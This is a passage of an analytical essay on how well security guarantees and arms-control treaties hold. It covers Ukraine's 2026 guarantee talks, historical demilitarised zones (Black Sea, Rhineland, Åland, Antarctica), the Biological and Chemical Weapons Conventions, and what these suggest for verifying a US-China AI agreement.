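| Response to a new attack | Consultation, and the Security Council if the attack is nuclear | Binding commitments, not yet final, that may include force | "Article 5-like", not yet defined |
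| Foreign troops in Ukraine | None | European-led force after a ceasefire | No American troops or bases |
| Approval | Leaders' signatures | Each country's legal procedures | Congress |

The Paris plan corrects several faults of the 1994 agreement. It provides for verification and for a body to decide on remedies, and it treats Ukraine's own army as the first line of defence. Its weak point is the American commitment. An early draft committed the United States to support the European force if Russia attacked it, but the final version had only "proposed U.S. support" (Stezhensky, 2026, *U.S. support clause vanishes from final Paris Declaration on Ukraine security*). The United States is not formally a signatory.

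The American offer remains vague. On 19 November Kushner said in Berlin that Russia was "comfortable" with guarantees based on Article 5 and that Trump was "open" to them (Arhirova, Hatton and Dazio, 2026, *Kushner says he believes Russia is 'comfortable' with NATO-like security guarantees*). He added that any deal needed monitoring and consequences for violations (Hindustan Times, *US envoy Kushner says Trump 'open' to NATO-style security guarantee for Ukraine*). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, publicly rejected even "quasi-membership" of NATO for Ukraine. The Americans have privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases in Ukraine (Kyiv Independent, 2026, *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*).

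Troops stationed in a country make a guarantee to it harder to ignore. In ForUA's *Гарантії без гарантів* (2026), Valeriy Chalyi, a former Ukrainian ambassador to Washington, names three things that make NATO's Article 5 believable: ratification by parliaments, joint military planning, and allied forces in the country, whom an attacker would have to fight. The current American offer might provide ratification. Congress can make a promise harder for a later president to drop, but it cannot force that president to go to war.

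On 22 November Kushner added the condition that Trump would give a guarantee only if the wider settlement made it "very unlikely that the guarantee would be used", according to Fakti.bg's *Kushner Proposes Guarantees for Ukraine, but No Automatic Protection*. A guarantor that commits itself only when the danger looks small shows the attacker its reluctance, though the condition makes some sense because every guarantor hopes never to have to act. Britain, by contrast, gave its promise in 1870 when two armies were already in the field.

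Russia's consent is a further difficulty. Rubio said on 9 November that any guarantee would have to be acceptable to Moscow. During peace talks in the spring of 2022, Russia wanted a clause under which the guarantors, Russia among them, would respond to an attack only if all of them agreed, as with the Luxembourg guarantee. This would have let Russia block any response, and Russia may not accept a guarantee without such a veto.

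The order of concessions also resembles 1994. After meeting Putin in Shenzhen, Trump said he did not want to talk about guarantees because "we got to get a deal first". Moscow demands the rest of Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine has spent years building fortifications, and American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from it in exchange for NATO membership. Membership would be a much stronger promise than anything Ukraine received in Budapest, but every ally would have to ratify it, and any of them could refuse after Ukraine had withdrawn. It would be safer for Ukraine to withdraw only after membership took effect, but Russia would be unlikely to wait.

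In late November Kyiv had still not seen an American commitment in writing (Zoria, 2026, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*). On 30 November Zelensky said that he had discussed specific options with the head of US European Command in Kyiv for the first time (Curran, 2026, *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate*). The next day Kushner said that the United States, Ukraine and the Europeans were still working out a common position to show Russia. Kuchma now wants any agreement to set out "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances", similar to what Britain put into its 1870 treaties.

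## Demilitarised zones: the Black Sea, the Rhineland, Åland and Antarctica

The promises to Belgium and Ukraine were not to invade, and a state breaks such a promise only when its army is already moving. A demilitarised zone, where the parties agree to keep no forces or fortifications, should give more warning. A fort takes months to build and a fleet takes years, so the other side has time to respond before the violator can use them. Russia nevertheless repudiated the neutrality of the Black Sea after fourteen years, and Germany sent troops into the Rhineland less than seventeen years after agreeing to demilitarise it. The Åland Islands in the Baltic have had no garrison for most of the time since 1856, and no state has openly built a fortified base in Antarctica since the Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961.

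### The Black Sea, 1856 to 1871

The *Treaty of Paris of 1856* ended the Crimean War, in which Britain, France, Ottoman Turkey and the Italian kingdom of Sardinia fought Russia. Article XI opened the Black Sea to all merchant ships and closed it "in perpetuity" to warships. Article XIII barred Russia and Turkey from keeping naval arsenals on the coast, and a separate agreement allowed each country ten small vessels for police work. There were no inspectors, but Article XII required both countries to admit foreign consuls to their ports. The consuls were there for trade, but a new dockyard would have been hard for them to miss. In May 1871, after the restrictions had ended, a British peer was still asking for consuls' reports on Russian arsenals, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

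The rules were the same for both countries but hurt Russia more. Turkey could keep a battle fleet in the Mediterranean and bring it through the straits at Constantinople in wartime, and the Sultan could let his allies' warships through as well. Russia would have had no Black Sea fleet to meet them. William Gladstone, then out of office, warned the House of Commons in 1856 that neutralisation would be "a series of pitfalls" in wartime.

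Benjamin Disraeli, the leader of the opposition, reminded the Commons in February 1871 that Russia had been ready to accept the allies' other terms at Vienna in 1855, and that the allies fought for another year because it refused the Black Sea clause (Hansard). He wanted to embarrass the government and may have exaggerated the clause's importance, but Russia clearly cared about it too. Mosse (1961), in *The End of the Crimean System*, writes that the Russians saw the clause as an intolerable insult and worked to get rid of it from the start.

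Russia still complied with the Black Sea restrictions for fourteen years. In June 1870 the British ambassador in St Petersburg predicted that Russia would demand an end to them at the first favourable opportunity. A month later France went to war with Prussia, and by the autumn it had lost its emperor and much of its army. On 31 October the Russian chancellor, Alexander Gorchakov, wrote to the other powers that Russia no longer considered itself bound. He argued that others had already broken the treaty by letting two Turkish provinces unite as Romania and by sending a few small warships into the straits.

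Russia gained little militarily from the breach. Before the announcement, a senior official told the Prussian envoy that Russia would probably not refortify Sevastopol or keep a strong squadron, and that British protests would probably have no effect. When Russia fought Turkey again in 1877, it still had no battle fleet in the Black Sea. Russia had mainly wanted to end a humiliation, and this motive also made the breach easier for the other powers to accept.

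Russia's fourteen years of compliance are some evidence that the guarantee deterred it. Under the condition from the Belgian case, a state keeps its promise if the chance of war (p) times the loss it expects from war (L) is greater than its gain from breaking the promise (G). Suppose Russia valued release from demilitarisation at 2 and expected to lose 10 in another war with the allies. A chance of war above 20% would then have deterred it. A chance that high was plausible while Britain and France could act together, but much less so once German armies were besieging Paris.

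### Why the guarantors did not act

Britain, Austria and France signed a second treaty two weeks after the peace of 1856 and had ratified it by 29 April, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain, Austria, and France*. They guaranteed Turkey's independence and agreed to treat any breach of the Treaty of Paris as a cause for war. If a breach occurred, they would agree on a response with Turkey and decide without delay how to use their forces. A junior member of a later British government called this guarantee "unconditional and unlimited" and said that France or Austria could have called on Britain to fight at any moment, according to Hansard, but neither country did so in 1870.

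France was in no position to fight anyone else. Austria had suggested a conference on the Black Sea clauses in 1867, so it could hardly treat their removal as a disaster. Even Turkey, which the treaty protected, did not want a war. The British ambassador in Constantinople reported that the grand vizier, Aali Pasha, was grateful to Britain for avoiding one, and that a war would have been "very ruinous" to Turkey.

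Gladstone, now prime minister, had never liked the Black Sea clause, although his government had promised to fight for Belgium only three months earlier. Britain was also badly prepared. Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, passed on a warning that Dover Castle could not hold out against a single ironclad warship. Gladstone interpreted the guarantee on the assumption that Turkey neither would nor could fight for itself. Mosse thinks this assumption was wrong, and also irrelevant because the three powers had guaranteed the strict enforcement of the Treaty of Paris, which Russia was refusing to obey.

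Britain did make one threat, apparently by accident. Granville sent a diplomat, Odo Russell, to see Bismarck at the Prussian headquarters in Versailles. Russell told Bismarck that the question would force Britain to go to war with Russia, "with or without allies". Gladstone complained that this "had not the slightest foundation". Bismarck proposed a conference soon afterwards, and Granville told Gladstone that he feared "our whole success" had come from the belief that Britain would fight. An empty threat may therefore have achieved more than the signed guarantee, although it led only to a conference.

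The conference opened in London in January 1871. The powers, including Russia, signed a declaration that no state could free itself from a treaty without the others' consent. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons on 13 March that the powers had that day signed a new treaty removing the Black Sea restrictions. In return, the Sultan could open the straits to friendly warships in peacetime if he needed them to uphold the rest of the 1856 settlement.

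British ministers said that they had gone into the conference with "no foregone conclusion". According to Hansard, one MP told the Commons on 30 March that a friend had counted 25 uses of this or similar phrases in the official papers. He also quoted the Russian ambassador in Constantinople as saying that the starting point "must, of course" be that neutralisation was over. He said the declaration on treaties only stated a principle "which nobody has denied". He was right about the outcome, as the conference ended neutralisation. Russia did at least endorse, in the declaration, the rule it had just broken, but only after it was sure of getting what it wanted.

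Granville had hoped that Prussia would join the guarantee as compensation. Bismarck replied that the German parliament would not ratify a promise to fight for other nations. The British then considered cancelling the guarantee, but Turkey apparently still valued it even though it had just failed. Aali objected that cancelling it would look like offering Russia the other cheek after a slap.

### The Rhineland, 1919 to 1936

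The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed after losing the First World War, demilitarised German land west of the Rhine and a 50-kilometre-wide strip to the east. Article 42 banned fortifications there. Article 43 banned troops, manoeuvres and permanent works for mobilisation, and Article 44 made any violation a "hostile act" against the treaty's signatories.

The allies applied these rules strictly at first. In 1924 they decided that German army musicians in the zone were a violation, according to the US State Department's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*. In 1929 they had Germany reduce some railway lines to a single track and shorten or remove 13 loading ramps, because the army could have used them to move troops. But allied soldiers occupied part of the Rhineland until 1930.

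Germany stood to gain far more from remilitarising the Rhineland than Russia had from ending the Black Sea's neutral status in 1870. While the Rhineland had no German troops, France could march into Germany's industrial west, which made it dangerous for Germany to attack France's allies, Poland and Czechoslovakia. With fortifications there, a small German force could hold off the French while the main army went east.

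France had never trusted the treaty articles alone. In 1919 Britain and the United States each promised to help it against German aggression, but the US Senate never considered the American promise, and the British promise could not take effect without it. Britain offered a guarantee by itself in 1922, but the French parliament opposed it. At Locarno in 1925, Germany, France and Belgium accepted their shared borders and the demilitarised zone, with Britain and Italy as guarantors.

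The Locarno treaty was a guarantee in the strict sense. After a flagrant breach, each of the other parties had to help the victim as soon as it was satisfied that there was unprovoked aggression and an urgent need to act. An "assembly of armed forces in the demilitarized zone" could create that need. Germany had also accepted Locarno by negotiation, whereas the victors had imposed Versailles. In May 1935 Adolf Hitler said that Germany would observe all its Locarno obligations as long as the others did.

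On 7 March 1936 the first of about 30,000 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland. Germany told the other parties to the Locarno treaty the same day that France had destroyed the treaty by making a defence pact with the Soviet Union. The other parties had rejected that argument the previous summer, and France now suggested putting it to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Germany also offered several new agreements, including a demilitarised zone on both sides of the border. This zone would have required France to give up the Maginot Line, its new frontier fortifications, and rely on a new promise from Germany, which had just broken the Locarno treaty.

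### A guarantee without a response

The Council of the League of Nations found on 19 March that Germany had broken Article 43. Germany voted against the finding but could not block it, because the rules did not count its vote towards unanimity. German troops nevertheless stayed in the Rhineland.

Britain, France, Belgium and Italy reached their own conclusions on the same day, and none of them claimed that the breach met Locarno's conditions for immediate help. They did not treat it as unprovoked aggression, and no German soldier had crossed a border. They left open whether garrisons spread across several cities counted as an "assembly" of forces, which was very generous to Germany because the zone was supposed to contain no German troops. They did not even ask Germany directly to withdraw the troops.

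They did propose an international force for a strip along the border, and Britain and Italy offered to support any measures all four agreed on. Germany rejected the proposals within a week. British, French and Belgian officers began joint talks in April, which was useful for a later war but did not affect the Rhineland. The League Council kept postponing a resolution on further action until 1939, and then never met again. According to the US State Department, no state ever took action under Article 44.

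France, Britain and Italy each had reasons to hold back. French generals overestimated the German force and said they would need a large mobilisation, which the government did not want to order weeks before an election. Many people in Britain thought the Germans were only moving into their own territory. Italy, one of the two guarantors, was under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia. Hitler reportedly said later that his troops would have had to retreat if France had marched. Historians disagree about this because some German units had orders to resist, but the French army was probably still stronger.

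Germany also broke the post-war settlement in steps. It announced its rearmament in 1935, entered the Rhineland in 1936, took Austria and the Czech borderlands in 1938, and occupied Prague in 1939. Suppose France would lose 10 units of value if the whole settlement collapsed, and 4 if it fought a war to defend it. France should then fight to save the whole settlement, but if Germany takes it in five steps and France loses 2 units in each, no single step justifies a war. France would act at the start only if it expected the other steps to follow, and in March 1936 Hitler offered new peace treaties to persuade it that they would not.

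Locarno's main weakness was that each guarantor judged for itself whether the conditions for acting against Germany were met, and nobody would punish a guarantor that did nothing. The threat to punish Germany was therefore itself an unenforced promise. The treaty's wording mattered less, because a government that wanted to act could easily have found that the conditions were met.

### Åland: broken in wartime and restored

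The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, at the entrance to the Gulf of Bothnia. Guns there can threaten the sea approaches to Stockholm. Russia took the islands from Sweden in 1809 and later began building a large fortress, which British and French forces destroyed in 1854. A convention attached to the Treaty of Paris then committed Russia not to fortify the islands or keep a military base on them.

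Russia tried to get out of its promise to keep the Åland Islands demilitarised in 1907 and 1908, but gave up after Sweden objected and Britain would not agree. In 1915, during the First World War, Russia put troops and coastal guns on the islands. It had made its promise only to Britain and France, which were now its allies and had no wish to weaken it. Sweden had the most to fear from the guns, but it was not a party to the convention.

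After the Russian Empire collapsed, Sweden, Finland and Germany agreed to have Åland's fortifications demolished. The League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland in 1921, with self-government for their Swedish-speaking people, and ten states signed a new convention that October. It demilitarised the islands in peacetime and neutralised them in war, so that nobody could use them for military operations. Finland could still send in a few warships for short visits, and could defend the islands if they were attacked. The League Council was to organise the response to a breach, without needing the accused state's vote. The islands' demilitarised status has outlasted the League, which dissolved in 1946 and was the only body responsible for protecting them.

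The Second World War interrupted Åland's demilitarisation twice more. Finland sent troops to the islands when the Soviet Union attacked in November 1939. The convention let Finland resist an attack, though the coastal batteries it installed are harder to justify. After the peace of March 1940, the Soviet Union insisted on a new agreement to remove the batteries, and gained a consulate on the islands, where staff could check that Finland complied. Finnish troops returned on 22 June 1941, the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and left after Finland's armistice with Moscow in 1944. The peace treaty of 1947 confirmed that the islands would stay demilitarised.

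Åland's status has therefore lasted mainly in the sense that it was restored after each war. It was restored in 1918 because each neighbour feared that another would put guns on the islands, and in 1944 because Finland had lost the war and had to accept Soviet terms. This suggests that a breach need not end an agreement if the surrounding states still prefer the old arrangement.

Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden followed in March 2024. Some Finnish politicians and former officers now want to end Åland's demilitarisation. They argue that Russia could seize the undefended islands in a surprise landing and then threaten the shipping Finland depends on. They also dislike the Russian consulate, which still has its monitoring role. Supporters of demilitarisation reply that Finland already has the right to defend the islands and could send troops quickly in a crisis, while a permanent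 garrison would mean breaking or renegotiating several treaties. The Finnish government said when it joined NATO that membership would not change Åland's status.

The critics' worry about a surprise landing is reasonable, because detection helps only if it comes early enough for someone to respond. A satellite would spot a new fort on Åland long before anyone finished it, but troops could land within hours.

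### Antarctica: inspection without penalties

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, along with all nuclear explosions. Soldiers and military equipment may still support scientific work.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty freezes the territorial claims. Seven of the signatories claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. No country has to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. This removed one of the main reasons to build a new base, which was to win territory.

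Any state with a substantial research programme in Antarctica can send its own observers to any station, at any time, without a vote or the host's permission. American observers visited Soviet stations in early 1964, months after Washington and Moscow had failed to agree on inspections for a complete nuclear test ban. Inspection was probably easier to accept in Antarctica because visitors to a polar station mostly saw scientific instruments, whereas visitors to a weapons laboratory could have learned military secrets. In the repeated game, this means that c, a state's loss from being inspected, was close to zero.

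The Antarctic Treaty doesn't require anyone to punish a violation. Its parties promise to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to stop others from breaking the rules. They must discuss their disputes, but a case goes to the International Court of Justice only if all sides to it agree.

The Antarctic Treaty's record is good. When Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, they did not carry the fighting into the treaty area, which begins at 60 degrees south, and both stayed in the treaty. However, an inspector who sees a satellite dish may not be able to tell whether it sends data to scientists, an army or both. Russian ships have also surveyed the seabed off Antarctica. A British academic told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that the surveys looked like preparation for extracting resources, but Russia says they are scientific.

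A sceptic would say that the Antarctic Treaty lasts because nobody wants anything there badly enough to cheat. The Arctic, which is also cold and remote, gives this view some support. It lies between Russia and North America, and both sides have put submarines, radar stations and airfields there. If a polar climate and scientific cooperation were enough to keep soldiers out, they should have kept them out of the Arctic too.

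But countries did have something at stake in Antarctica before the treaty. In 1952 Argentine troops fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, and a year later the British dismantled Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island. Each country seems to have worried more about another taking the land than about using it itself. That is close to a trust dilemma, and the treaty removed much of the fear by freezing the claims and allowing inspection.

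So the sceptic is mostly right that there was little temptation to cheat, but the treaty also helped to keep it low. The treaty would face a harder test if mining became profitable. A 1991 protocol bans mining, and from 2048 any state with voting rights can call for a review of how the protocol works.

### Gain, visibility and response

| | Black Sea | Rhineland | Åland | Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
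| Gain from a violation | National honour, and later a fleet | Protection from France while attacking eastwards | Control of nearby shipping, mostly in wartime | Little so far |
| Visibility | High: consuls in the ports | High: troops marching through cities | High for forts, but a landing would be quick | High for bases, lower for dual-use equipment |
| Who was to respond | Britain, Austria and France, by treaty | Locarno parties, immediately | Britain and France, then the League | Nobody in particular |
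| Outcome | Repudiated in 1870 and abolished in 1871 | Remilitarised in 1936 without a military response | Broken in both world wars and restored | No open military breach |

Visibility does not explain why some zones lasted and others failed. Russia and Germany both announced what they were doing, since they could not have hidden it for long. Announcing it also let them present a legal excuse and offer to negotiate, which gave reluctant guarantors an alternative to fighting.

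The Black Sea and the Rhineland also had the strongest written guarantees, while Antarctica has none. States probably demand stronger guarantees where they expect someone to cheat, so this pattern doesn't show that guarantees are useless or harmful. Four zones are too few to separate the effect of the guarantees from the difficulty of the cases, though statistical studies of ceasefires tend to find that demilitarised zones help peace to last.

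Deterrence also depends on whether the injured side can answer a breach by ending its own restraint. If one country built a fortified base in Antarctica, the others could build bases too, and everyone would lose what they had gained from the treaty. When Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936, France had no demilitarised zone of its own to reoccupy. Turkey could rebuild its Black Sea fleet, but that hardly worried Russia, which wanted the restrictions gone. Both zones therefore depended on some country being willing to fight. A halt to advanced AI in both the United States and China would be mutual, as in Antarctica, but each country would have far more to gain from cheating.

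The best comparison is between the two restrictions that Russia accepted in 1856, which the same victors imposed in the same settlement. Russia repudiated the Black Sea clause as soon as France could no longer oppose it, but it did not fortify Åland at the same time, although it could have used the same excuse. The Black Sea clause left Russia's whole southern coast without a fleet, whereas fortifying Åland would mainly have alarmed Sweden. Russia fortified the islands only in 1915, when war with Germany had made them useful and the two countries with a right to object were its allies.

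## A ban without inspection: the Biological Weapons Convention

A laboratory that makes biological weapons is easier to hide than a fleet or a fortress because it can look like a vaccine plant from outside. States nevertheless banned these weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Western governments had no firm proof of this until an insider fled in 1989.

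### What the treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons, so states could still make and store them. Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them. The treaty took effect in March 1975, and *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) puts its membership at 189 states.

Article I bans any kind or amount of a disease agent or toxin that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons* quotes it. It does not list forbidden agents. A hospital may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but an army may not store them for use in war.

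CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains two advantages of this approach, known as the general purpose criterion. The criterion leaves medical research alone, and it covers diseases that nobody has discovered yet, whereas a list would soon be out of date. But anyone checking compliance has to judge what a laboratory is for, and a state can always claim that its work is defensive.

The convention's remedies for a breach are weak. Under Article V, the parties consult each other about problems. Article VI lets them ask the UN Security Council to investigate a breach, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, but the Soviet Union was one of the five countries with a veto over the Council's decisions. Only Russia has ever used Article VI, in 2022, to support a debunked story about biological weapons in Ukraine, according to doc.surf's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The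 Council rejected its request for an investigation. The treaty sets no penalties, so its guarantee is unenforced as well as unverified.

### The secret programme

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the Soviet Union decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger programme based on the new science of genetic engineering. A top-secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business but answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972.

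The Soviet programme became the largest of its kind any country has undertaken, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Estimates of its peak staff run as high as about 60,000. It was more secret than the nuclear programme, because nuclear weapons were legal. In the early 1990s, researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about their Cold War strategy, and Zilinskas found that the word "biological" never appears in the two published volumes.

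An accident nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated this when the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story at meetings in the United States, and some leading American scientists found it plausible. One of them, Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, a pattern that inspectors with a right to visit could have found in 1979.

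Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev the following year but kept the matter private, partly because they wanted his cooperation on nuclear arms and German reunification. Their experts visited some Biopreparat sites in January 1991 but met evasion and locked doors. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

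President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and he ordered the programme closed. That September, Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its sites. According to Zilinskas, the defence ministry undermined Yeltsin and never opened its biological institutes to outsiders. Since Vladimir Putin took power, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

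### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Some of the people involved believed that the United States was cheating too. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years with reporters watching. Four Soviet officials toured a former weapons site in August 1972, but their leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg later interviewed scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended KGB briefings where they heard that the United States still had a weapons programme.

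Soviet officials theorised that the Americans had moved the work into universities and private companies. The United States could not easily disprove this, because closing known laboratories does not show that there are no others. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that American intelligence encouraged the theory by spreading false stories of a continuing American programme, and that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon as a result. If so, the United States was undermining the confidence that cooperation in a trust dilemma requires.

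Fear of American cheating is only part of the explanation. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen raw reports showing that the American programme had ended, but that these reports did not necessarily reach decision-makers. Several of those who passed on warnings about the American threat also benefited from them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics. He reportedly said nobody would fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing weapons programme, which some officials considered useless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons, and the supposed American programme gave him a reason to expand it.

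Brezhnev took little interest in military details and left them to the defence ministry. He had other reasons to approve a large programme. In 1971 he reportedly defended better relations with the West by telling the Politburo that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and would meanwhile continue "massive military programs". The General Staff also worried about a war with the United States or China and wanted weapons that neither expected.

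Some Soviet officials seem to have been in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a trust dilemma. Better inspections might have reassured the fearful ones. Alibek wrote that he became convinced the American programme was over when he visited former weapons sites in December 1991. But Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would still have wanted their budgets, and generals who hoped to surprise an enemy would have gained even more if the enemy had really disarmed.

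### What it cost

The Soviet Union suffered very little for breaking the treaty. Pasechnik fled fourteen years after it took effect. When detection takes that long, deterrence in the repeated game with one round a year requires a discount factor (d) of at least 0.95, so a government would have to be very patient to be deterred.

Even that figure assumes that the other side eventually responds by cheating too. The United States had given up biological weapons before the treaty existed, because it saw little military use for them, and it did not rebuild them after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated. Soviet cheating therefore did not put American restraint at risk. The United States later helped pay to dismantle a huge Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was sensible but did not punish the violation.

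The breach did harm the Soviet Union in other ways. The programme took money and scientists from a country short of both, and the accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. Zilinskas points out that secrecy also made the weapons useless as a deterrent. In 1938 a Soviet marshal had announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer a biological attack in kind. After 1972 no Soviet leader could make that threat without admitting to a breach.

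### Whether the ban has worked

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) defends the treaty's record. Biological weapons have not spread widely over the past fifty years, though many observers expected them to. No government today admits to having them or argues that using them would be legitimate. Even the Soviet Union hid its programme, which suggests that open possession would have damaged it politically.

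It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the treaty caused. American compliance is poor evidence, because the United States had already renounced the weapons. Many other members have neither the wish nor the means to make them, and for most armies they are unpredictable and dangerous to handle. It is also uncertain which members comply. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny. The political damage from openly possessing the weapons gives cheats a strong reason to hide them, which may have made cheats harder to catch.

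Inspections would not have solved everything. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but made biological weapons before ratifying it in 1991. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than any treaty would normally allow, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive programme until 1995.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has most of what the BWC lacks. Members declare their stocks and chemical plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. The inspectors watched members destroy all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes in total. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

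Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The OPCW's council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours, and the accused has no vote. This power is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft AI agreement, under which the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Yet no member has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and lead the accused to demand one in return.

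States have still broken the ban. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. International investigators concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons against civilians. A British defence official told a conference that the destruction of chemical weapons was "one of the great success stories of international arms control", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. He also accused Russia of continuing to use them, which Russia denies.

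Both of his claims can be true. Inspections worked well where governments had decided to disarm and wanted others to see it, and they made it harder for Syria to deny what it had done. But they could not ensure that Syria was punished. Its ally's veto protected it from the Security Council, much as a Soviet veto would have blocked a complaint under the BWC.

### Attempts to add inspections

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, laboratory visits and investigations of suspected breaches to the BWC. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that year. The US government argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose commercial secrets and American work on defences against biological attack. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier.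 The American objection reflects the tradeoff between inspection and secrecy, and it is stronger in biology than in most fields because so much legitimate work looks suspicious.

The members did not return to verification seriously until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. They had hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but its December session ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). At the annual meeting of all the parties a few days later, governments could not even agree on a programme of work (UNODA, 2025).

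Two disputes slowed the group's next session, in February 2026. The first was over what verification should cover: the United States wanted to limit it to the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing stocks, while other states wanted to include further obligations, such as sharing biotechnology for peaceful use. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) describes the second, over whether every measure must be legally binding or voluntary ones could also help. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the whole report.

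By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text. That figure overstates how close they are to success, because on verification the report would mainly set up another working group to discuss the subject, and governments need not stand by any wording they have agreed if the report as a whole fails. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) expresses doubt about whether the August progress was enough to finish on time. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Even if delegates reach a deal, the treaty will have no inspectors for years.

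### How far AI resembles biology

In AI research, as in biology, the same methods serve peaceful and dangerous purposes, and a small team can use them in an ordinary building. A forbidden AI project could hide inside a commercial company, as Biopreparat hid among real drug factories. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft have most of the BWC's problems, because an inspector would have to find ideas and judge their purpose.

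Scher hopes that whistleblowers would expose such a project, but the Soviet case is discouraging. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and none reached the West with a full account until seventeen years after the treaty was signed. The Soviet Union controlled foreign travel and told each worker as little as possible. China could probably keep a similar secret more easily than the United States.

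Ovchinnikov's success is also a warning for AI. He won funding by telling Soviet leaders that a rival was ahead and would turn the technology into a weapon. American AI companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation have a similar reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, and Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate the American one. Leaders in both countries depend on such experts to explain the technology.

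The similarity is much weaker for large training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is as much as a small city and far more than any weapons laboratory needed. Inspectors checking a compute limit would also not face the problem of judging intent that they would face under the BWC. AI treaties could therefore be easier to verify than the BWC, as long as dangerous systems need that much hardware.

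The temptation to cheat on an AI agreement would be greater, however. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally because it had nuclear weapons and expected to lose little. Neither it nor China would give up advanced AI on those terms, so any restraint would have to be mutual. A country that cheated would then at least risk losing the other's restraint, a risk the Soviet Union never faced.

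That threat would deter only if the other side could still catch up after discovering the breach. The Soviet Union's secret weapons never gave it lasting superiority over the United States, which is why the BWC could survive such a large breach for so long. A secret AI project might give a country a permanent advantage in far less than seventeen years.

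## What studies of many treaties find

Individual cases can be chosen to support almost any view of treaties. The Soviet Union cheated on the BWC, while no state has openly broken the military ban in Antarctica. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing large numbers of treaties, ceasefires and alliances. Their main difficulty is selection, because states choose which promises to make. A government that doesn't want a weapon loses nothing by signing a ban on it, and will comply whether or not the ban has any effect.

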